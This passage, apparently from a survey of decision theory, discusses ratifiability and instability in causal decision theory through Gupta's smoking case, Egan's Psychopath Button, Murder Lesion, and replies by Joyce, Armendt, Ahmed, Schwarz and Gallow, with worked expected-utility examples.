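| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that each choice would make Paul 95% confident that he is the matching type, with the remaining 5% divided equally between the other two. The options then have these expected utilities:

| What Paul supposes he will do | Smoke cigars | Smoke cigarettes | Abstain |
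|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke cigars | 8.8 | 9.725 | 0.025 |
| Smoke cigarettes | 9.725 | 8.8 | 0.025 |
| Abstain | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.95 |

Abstaining is the only ratifiable option, so both of Egan's rules select it. Yet Paul can expect 8.8 if he smokes either product and less than 1 if he abstains. Egan judged abstaining clearly the wrong choice and concluded that cases like Gupta's refute every form of ratificationism. Skyrms's shell game has the same structure, with ten cents under the only ratifiable shell and much larger sums under the other two.

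A small change in the numbers makes the lexical rule look even worse. If each choice made Paul only 90% confident of his type, then on the supposition that he abstains, both kinds of smoking would be worth 0.95 and abstaining 0.9. No option would then be ratifiable, and under the rule he should smoke. At 91%, abstaining becomes ratifiable again, so under the rule he should abstain. It is hard to believe that one more percentage point of confidence should make him give up an option with an evidential value of about 8.6 for one with a value of about 0.9.

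However, this complaint compares evidential values, and a causalist may ask why those matter. If Paul is the abstaining type, smoking won't turn him into someone who benefits from it. Whether he has a causal reason to smoke depends on c, his unconditional credence that he is the abstaining type. Abstaining has a causal expected utility of c, and the better of the two smoking options has at least 9.5 × (1 − c). Smoking therefore has the higher causal expected utility whenever c is below about 0.905.

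If Paul is undecided and thinks the three types equally likely, he can object to abstaining without evidential reasoning. CDT assigns each kind of smoking a value of about 6.3 and abstaining about 0.3. The ratifiability rules override this ranking merely because deciding on either kind of smoking would make the other look slightly better. But if Paul is nearly sure that he will abstain, he should also be nearly sure that he is the abstaining type, and CDT then recommends abstaining. Insisting that he should smoke because smokers do better would be reasoning like a one-boxer. Gupta's case is therefore a good objection to putting ratifiability first, but a causalist needn't accept that abstaining is irrational no matter what Paul believes.

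### Repairs

Egan's conclusion covers any rule that always ranks ratifiable options above unratifiable ones, but not every rule that uses ratifiability. Weirich's two-stage rule from the 1980s, for example, discards an option only when another looks better and no series of switches leads back. In Gupta's case, cigars lead to cigarettes and cigarettes lead back to cigars, so the first stage keeps both, along with abstaining. The second stage, which resembles an evidential ranking, then favours smoking. The rule also recommends against pressing the button. But its second stage would also send Sobel's man to the lobby, so in that case it has the same fault as the lexical rule.

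Johan Gustafsson replied to Egan in 2011 with a new form of ratificationism, meant to give the intuitive answers in the smoking case, the Psychopath Button and Gupta's case alike. Such a repair can't simply readmit any unratifiable option with a higher expected payoff than the ratifiable ones. That rule would readmit taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so a causalist would gain nothing by adopting it.

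Harper's mixed acts offer another solution. Suppose Paul plans to toss a coin to choose between cigars and cigarettes, and this plan would convince him that he is one of the two smoking types, each equally likely. Cigars and cigarettes would each be worth 9.5 to him and abstaining would be worth nothing, so the mixed act would be ratifiable. This depends on how the lesions affect people who toss coins, which isn't specified in the story.

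In 2022 David James Barnett proposed treating ratifiability as a matter of degree. One simple way to measure the degree is to ask how much better or worse an option is than its alternative, on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz calls this quantity the "improvement news", following J. Dmitri Gallow's work of 2020. For options A and B it is:

U(A | A) − U(B | A)

In Paul's button case, pressing scores −85 and refraining scores −5. Both are unratifiable, but refraining is much less so. This reflects the idea that pressing would be a far worse mistake, and it doesn't require Paul to compare how well people who press and people who refrain do on average.

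The measure is less favourable to Egan in Murder Lesion. With the credences of 0.2 and 0.8 used earlier, shooting and not shooting both score −6. If Mary's credence that she would hit were 0.4 given that she shoots and 0.9 given that she doesn't, shooting would score −2 and not shooting −8, so the measure would favour shooting. EDT would still recommend not shooting, since it values shooting at −2. This may help to explain why people's intuitions about Mary are less uniform than their intuitions about Paul. In the popcorn case, going scores 3.5 and staying only 0.75, so the measure favours going to the lobby, whereas Harper's rule would have the man stay.

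In Gupta's case, the result depends on how one extends the measure to three options. If Paul compares each option with its best alternative, abstaining scores 0.475 and each kind of smoking scores −0.925, so abstaining wins again. If he compares the options in pairs, smoking cigars beats abstaining by 8.775 to 0.475. Smoking cigarettes beats abstaining by the same margin, and the two kinds of smoking tie.

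Comparing options in pairs gives the intuitive answer here, but it can also produce a cycle. In one example, a perfect predictor puts a dollar in one of three boxes, A, B or C, depending on which box he predicts the agent will take. If he predicts A, he puts the dollar in C; if he predicts B, in A; and if he predicts C, in B. Taking A scores 0 against B, while B scores −1 against A, so A is preferable to B. By the same reasoning, B is preferable to C and C is preferable to A. Pairwise comparison therefore needs a further rule for choosing when each option is worse than another.

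## Whether instability answers Egan's objection (from 2008)

Egan's Psychopath Button case is unstable, but it is harder to say whether this helps CDT. Egan could accept that the case is unstable and still object that CDT advises Paul to press the button while he is nearly sure that he won't. A defender of CDT has to explain why Paul shouldn't act on that advice, or why it isn't bad advice, and then say what he should do.

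### Where Paul's deliberation ends

With the payoffs and credences used earlier, Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 + 0.9s, where s is his act probability for pressing. Pressing then has an expected utility of 5 − 90s, and refraining always has an expected utility of 0.

| Act probability of pressing | Credence that he is a psychopath | Expected utility of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 4.1 |
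| 0.03 | 0.077 | 2.3 |
| 0.056 (1/18) | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | −4 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −40 |

Paul begins in the top row, where pressing looks better, so he becomes more inclined to press. If his probability of pressing rises above 1/18, refraining looks better and he becomes less inclined to press. He has no reason to change his mind only when that probability is exactly 1/18. He is then 90% confident that he is not a psychopath and about 94% confident that he will refrain, and both acts have an expected utility of 0.

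So once Paul has finished deliberating, CDT recommends neither pressing nor refraining. Its defenders disagree about whether he has to finish deliberating before he acts.

### Acting before equilibrium

Frank Arntzenius thought CDT needed an amendment. In *No Regrets* (2007, in print 2008), he proposed that a rational person should never be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He also required her credences to be in deliberational equilibrium. Armendt explains that Arntzenius treated the step-by-step model of deliberation only as a way to see that an equilibrium exists, since an ideally rational person would have had the right credences from the start. Arntzenius also identified mixed acts with states of belief, so Paul performs a mixed act if he acts while 1/18 confident that he will press. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many such cases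 this proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that CDT needs no amendment because it already forbids Paul to act on his first calculation. Suppose a blackjack player has seen only one of her two cards and calculates that she would probably do better to take another. If she can look at her second card for free, it would be foolish to act on that estimate without looking. Joyce holds that an agent should always evaluate her acts with her current credences, but should act on the evaluation only when those credences reflect all the free evidence about what her acts would cause. That evidence includes the expected utilities she has just calculated. If shooting looks best to her, she has reason to think that she will shoot, and therefore that she has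 the lesion.

In Joyce's version of Murder Lesion, the target is a despot. Shooting is worth 10 if the agent hits him and −30 if she misses, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% shoot and always miss; of those who lack it, 10% shoot and always hit. The agent's initial credence that she has the lesion is 0.20, so shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. That makes her more inclined to shoot, which is evidence that she has the lesion. She reaches equilibrium when her credence in the lesion is 0.25 and shooting is worth 0. If her credences in the lesion conditional on each act stay fixed, her probability of shooting rises from 0.24 to about 0.32 at equilibrium. CDT then permits her to shoot, to refrain, or to toss a coin of any bias to decide.

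This result requires her inclinations to be evidence about the lesion. Joyce's condition is that her credence in the lesion must change if she learns that shooting has any expected utility other than 0. Suppose instead that a chance device in her brain switches the lesion on with probability 0.2 at the moment of choice. Her inclinations are then no evidence about the lesion, so her credence stays at 0.2 and CDT recommends shooting. Joyce accepts this because the case is no different from having a gun that misfires 20% of the time.

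The condition could also fail in a harder case for CDT, where an agent can't observe her own leanings and learns what she is doing only by watching herself do it. Shooting would still be strong evidence of the lesion, but she could not use that evidence in time. In *CDT for reflective agents*, Schwarz replies that real agents are not like that, and that ideally rational ones plausibly aren't either. He also doubts that Paul's starting point makes sense for a rational agent. If Paul knew that he was rational and that pressing was the rational choice, he would expect to press, and couldn't remain confident that he was not a psychopath.

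Armendt defends CDT without requiring agents to reach equilibrium. On his account, CDT endorses, at each moment of deliberation, the act with the highest expected utility by the agent's current credences. It endorses shooting while Mary thinks she lacks the lesion, but refraining once she expects to shoot and therefore to miss. Armendt argues that Egan uses Mary's later beliefs to judge an endorsement based on her earlier ones. This is a good answer to the charge that CDT endorses acts that people confidently expect to turn out worse, because CDT no longer endorses shooting by the time Mary has that expectation.

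However, Armendt's account allows Paul to press if he stops deliberating early, and he might have good reason to stop. Under Skyrms's multiplying rule, with death scored as 0, he would need about seventy rounds to raise his act probability from 0.01 to 0.05. People who think Paul should refrain would probably still think so if he were in a hurry. Armendt suggests that an agent who recognizes the pattern can skip the calculation and just pick, since she knows the acts would end up tied.

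In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow objects that CDT never really permits an act if it withdraws the permission as soon as the agent chooses it. Armendt compares CDT to an adviser who changes his advice as new information arrives. The comparison explains why the advice changes, but advice that always changes when the client follows it doesn't help the client much.

### Whether regret counts twice

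At equilibrium, Paul knows that he will regret whichever act he performs. Joyce rejects Arntzenius's maxim because he thinks that expected utility already includes whatever matters about this regret. The expected utility of pressing is the average of the values it would have after each decision, weighted by how likely Paul is to make that decision. At equilibrium:

U(press) = 1/18 × (−85) + 17/18 × 5 = 0

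The −85 measures how bad pressing would look to an agent who had decided to press, so penalizing pressing again for being unratifiable would count the same consideration twice.

Foreseen regret should sometimes change a decision. If an expert tells you that you will regret eating a very hot pepper, you learn something about the pepper and should immediately find eating it less appealing. Paul learns nothing comparable from knowing that he would regret pressing, because he would regret refraining too. At equilibrium, he thinks there is a 10% chance that pressing would be a mistake that leaves him 90 worse off, and a 90% chance that refraining would be a mistake that leaves him 10 worse off, so the expected loss is 9 either way.

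A critic can object that the −85 gets a weight of only 1/18 because Paul probably won't press, which seems an odd reason to discount it when he is considering whether to press. Joyce answers that Paul can't have the evidence that a final decision would give him until it is too late to use it, and that he can't accurately estimate his situation by supposing that he has evidence he lacks. This is the ordinary causalist reply to EDT, and people who accept it in Newcomb's problem have little reason to reject it here.

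Joyce applies the same reasoning to Gupta's case, where abstaining is the only ratifiable option. If the agent has a strong urge to smoke, he is nearly certain he will choose cigars or cigarettes, and abstaining has a much lower expected utility than either. Joyce concludes that it would be crazy to abstain merely because abstaining is ratifiable.

This depends on how likely the agent initially thinks he is to abstain. If he is already nearly sure that he will abstain, CDT favours abstaining, and deliberation makes him surer still. The case therefore has two equilibria, one in which he is undecided between cigars and cigarettes and one in which he is certain that he will abstain. Joyce's argument covers only agents who start closer to smoking. According to Gallow, Arntzenius instead ranked the equilibria and permitted only acts that have some probability in one of the best equilibria. Schwarz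 also prefers a rule of this kind. But such a rule needs a measure of how good an equilibrium is, and an evidential measure would reintroduce the comparison that causalists reject.

### Permission or requirement

Egan's informants thought that Paul should refrain, not merely that he may. Their view is most compelling when the correlation is nearly perfect. Suppose pressing would make Paul 99.9% sure that he is a psychopath, and refraining would make him 99.9% sure that he isn't. The acts still tie at equilibrium, where his probability of pressing is about 0.10. Yet he will almost certainly die if he presses and will certainly be fine if he refrains. If many people in his position acted with these probabilities, their average payoff would be about −8.9, while people who always refrained would get 0.

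Joyce holds that the correlation makes no difference, however strong it is. Although people who shoot almost always miss, those who don't almost always pass up an excellent chance to kill the despot. One-boxers also use the argument from average payoffs against causalists. But in Newcomb's problem CDT gives a reason to take both boxes, whereas it gives Paul no reason to press the button. This raises the question of why Paul shouldn't break the tie in favour of refraining.

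He can do so, but he can't plan on it. If he knew that he always broke such ties by refraining, he would be nearly certain that he would refrain. Under the original credences, pressing would then be worth 5, so there would be no tie. Joyce's permission to pick in any way one likes has the same problem. If Paul plans to toss a fair coin, and pressing after a toss is as strong evidence of psychopathy as any other pressing, his probability of pressing is 0.5 and pressing is worth −40. Joyce avoids this for mixed acts by assuming that a decision to randomize is no evidence about the lesion, but Egan's story doesn't specify whether it is.

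Joyce also doubts that the intuition deserves much weight. Psychologists have found many stable and widely shared errors in how people judge decisions, including a tendency to treat losses differently from missed gains. Refraining looks like the status quo, while shooting looks like a gamble. To counteract this, Joyce redescribes the case so that the despot is on his way to murder ten innocent people. Letting him do it is worth −10, killing him 0, and missing −40. The differences between the values are the same as before, yet some people feel less comfortable about refraining. Joyce also suspects that when the correlation is nearly perfect, readers stop thinking of the agent as free to choose and assume that the lesion settles what she does.

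Armendt agrees that framing might play some part, but thinks that people mainly follow Mary's deliberation for one step and then stop. They notice that if she leans towards shooting she probably has the lesion, but not that leaning towards refraining is evidence that she lacks it. This explains the intuition about Mary fairly well. It is a less convincing explanation of why some readers who understand the whole cycle still think that Paul must refrain.

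In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) attributes the intuition to risk aversion. He uses Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version of expected utility, which takes the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by a reduced probability of getting it. In the example, death is worth −1,000, a world without psychopaths is worth 100, and Paul is 95% confident that he is not a psychopath. Ordinary CDT values pressing at 45. If a risk-averse Paul squares the probability of the good outcome, pressing is worth −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25, so he should refrain. His credence would still be 95% if he were certain to refrain, so refraining is now stable. A causalist can take this as a reason to adopt the risk-weighted theory, or can reject risk aversion as irrational and dismiss the intuition too.

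The explanation from risk aversion depends heavily on the numbers. With the payoffs used here, −90 and 10, the same weighting makes pressing worth 0.25 when Paul is certain to refrain, so the case remains unstable, although his act probability for pressing at equilibrium falls to about 1 in 700. With near-perfect correlation, that probability rises back to about 1 in 20, because refraining would make him almost certain that he was safe, and even a risk-averse person would then want to press. Risk aversion therefore explains least in the version where refraining seems most clearly right.

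Solomon's main target was a newer case from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells (2019), in which equilibrium deliberation does not help CDT. An agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, which a reliable predictor has filled. If he predicted that she would take a particular box, he put $100 in the other one. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Whatever she believes about the prediction, at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more, so CDT never permits taking the envelope, although people who take a box usually find it empty. With the squared weighting and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Solomon's agent ends up about 85% likely to take the envelope.

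Other philosophers have taken the intuition more seriously. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, finds Egan's counterexamples compelling and develops a theory that accommodates them while staying as close to CDT as possible. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that a rational agent should allow for her uncertainty about which decision theory is right, and that this makes sense of people's different reactions to the smoking case and the Button.

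In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) use these cases to argue for functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if her decision algorithm produced each possible output. They conclude that Paul should refrain, assuming that his algorithm determines how he behaves in general and therefore whether he is a psychopath. The journal version gives the opposite verdict on Murder Lesion. There the lesion affects which hard-wired disposition an agent has, and that disposition sometimes overrides her algorithm. When it doesn't, her choice is no evidence about the lesion, so she should rely on the initial 20% and shoot. Soares and Levinstein note that one could model the Button this way too, so their verdict on Paul depends on what psychopathy is. They also acknowledge that the theory still lacks a full account of what would be true if an algorithm gave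 an output it doesn't in fact give.

### Ahmed's argument for pressing

Ahmed has argued that causalists should reject Egan's intuition outright. Ahmed (2012), in *Push the Button*, maintains that if Paul ought to refrain, then preferences in a related case must be intransitive, which he considers untenable. Schwarz sets out the version in Ahmed's 2014 book. Call the original button A. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it is no evidence of psychopathy and carries a small fee, worth 1. The argument compares two further choices:

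- If Paul can press B or do nothing, he should press B. He is 95% confident that he is not a psychopath, so B is worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 91 = 4.
- If he must press either A or B, CDT recommends A, which is better by 1 whether or not he is a psychopath.

So A is better than B, and B is better than doing nothing. By transitivity, A is better than doing nothing, and Paul should press it in Egan's case. An evidentialist can avoid this conclusion by preferring B to A, because pressing A would be terrible news. The argument is therefore a problem only for those who accept causal reasoning about A and B but share Egan's intuition about the Button.

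Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on the choice Paul faces. When Paul must press one of the buttons, he expects to press A, so he becomes 95% confident that he is a psychopath. A is then worth −85 and B −86. When he can press A or do nothing, he ends up undecided and A is worth 0. The ranking of A above B carries over only if his beliefs do, and there is no reason they should, because what he expects to do depends on his other options. Schwarz also finds the forced choice peculiar, because the psychopaths die whichever button Paul presses, so pressing A shows only that he won't pay the fee for nothing. For that to be evidence of psychopathy, psychopaths would have to be unusually likely to follow CDT.

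This reply depends on Schwarz's view that CDT should sometimes recommend a state of indecision instead of an act. Ahmed objects that Paul seems to give up his agency if he is indifferent between two acts but confident that he will perform one of them. Schwarz compares Paul to someone who faces two equally good stacks of hay and has resolved to take the left one. The comparison is imperfect, because resolving to refrain makes pressing look better, but resolving to take the left stack has no such effect on the right one. Schwarz also suggests that some process below conscious reasoning might select the act, with probabilities that match Paul's inclinations. Paul would then control his state of indecision but not fully control what he does.

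In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz raises a further problem for that suggestion, which is his own. Suppose Death predicts straight decisions correctly 60% of the time but always foresees how indecision will end. The man in Damascus has a 40% chance of survival if he decides on a city and no chance if he remains undecided, yet neither city is ratifiable. Schwarz isn't sure what the man should do. In a comment on the post, Gallow replies that causalists shouldn't count indecision as an option, because if it were one, the theory could both require and forbid it.

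### The price of stability

Gallow is among those who would prefer a decision theory whose advice doesn't change with the agent's act probabilities. He calls a theory stable if it can rank every option using only the value of each act in each state of the world and the agent's credence in each state conditional on each act. EDT is stable. He proves that no plausible stable theory satisfies a causal form of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, which CDT does satisfy. Suppose that your choice doesn't influence whether E is true, and that A and B are equally rational on the supposition that E is false. The principle then says that A is at least as rational as B if and only if A is at least as rational as B on the supposition that E is true.

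A version of Death in Damascus illustrates the proof. Death is a perfect predictor, but there is a 10% chance that he is away. If Death is away, the man will die of plague in Aleppo but live if he stays in Damascus, so staying is better. If Death isn't away, the cities are symmetric, so a stable theory must rank them equally. The Sure Thing Principle then implies that staying is better overall.

But the principle also makes it irrelevant how much is at stake given each choice. Suppose we add a state in which every option has the same outcome, and which is likely only if the man stays. This shrinks the difference between the cities given that he stays. Under the principle, he must ignore the added state, so this change can't affect the ranking. The ranking can then depend only on the fact that going is better if he stays and staying is better if he goes. That is symmetric, so the cities must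 tie, which contradicts the earlier result.

Gallow needs two other assumptions for this proof, both of which are hard to deny. A theory must never recommend an option whose best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative, and a risk-neutral agent must treat expected amounts like known ones. He also notes that the equilibrium theories of Skyrms and Joyce violate the principle, even though they aren't stable by his definition, because their advice can depend on where deliberation starts.

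The step about stakes applies to the Button. Pressing is worse by 85 if we suppose that Paul presses, and better by 5 if we suppose that he refrains. If the sizes of these differences can't matter, the two acts must tie, and a stable theory can't require Paul to refrain on the grounds that pressing would be the far bigger mistake. Anyone who wants a stable theory that requires a risk-neutral Paul to refrain must therefore give up the Sure Thing Principle, as evidentialists already do.
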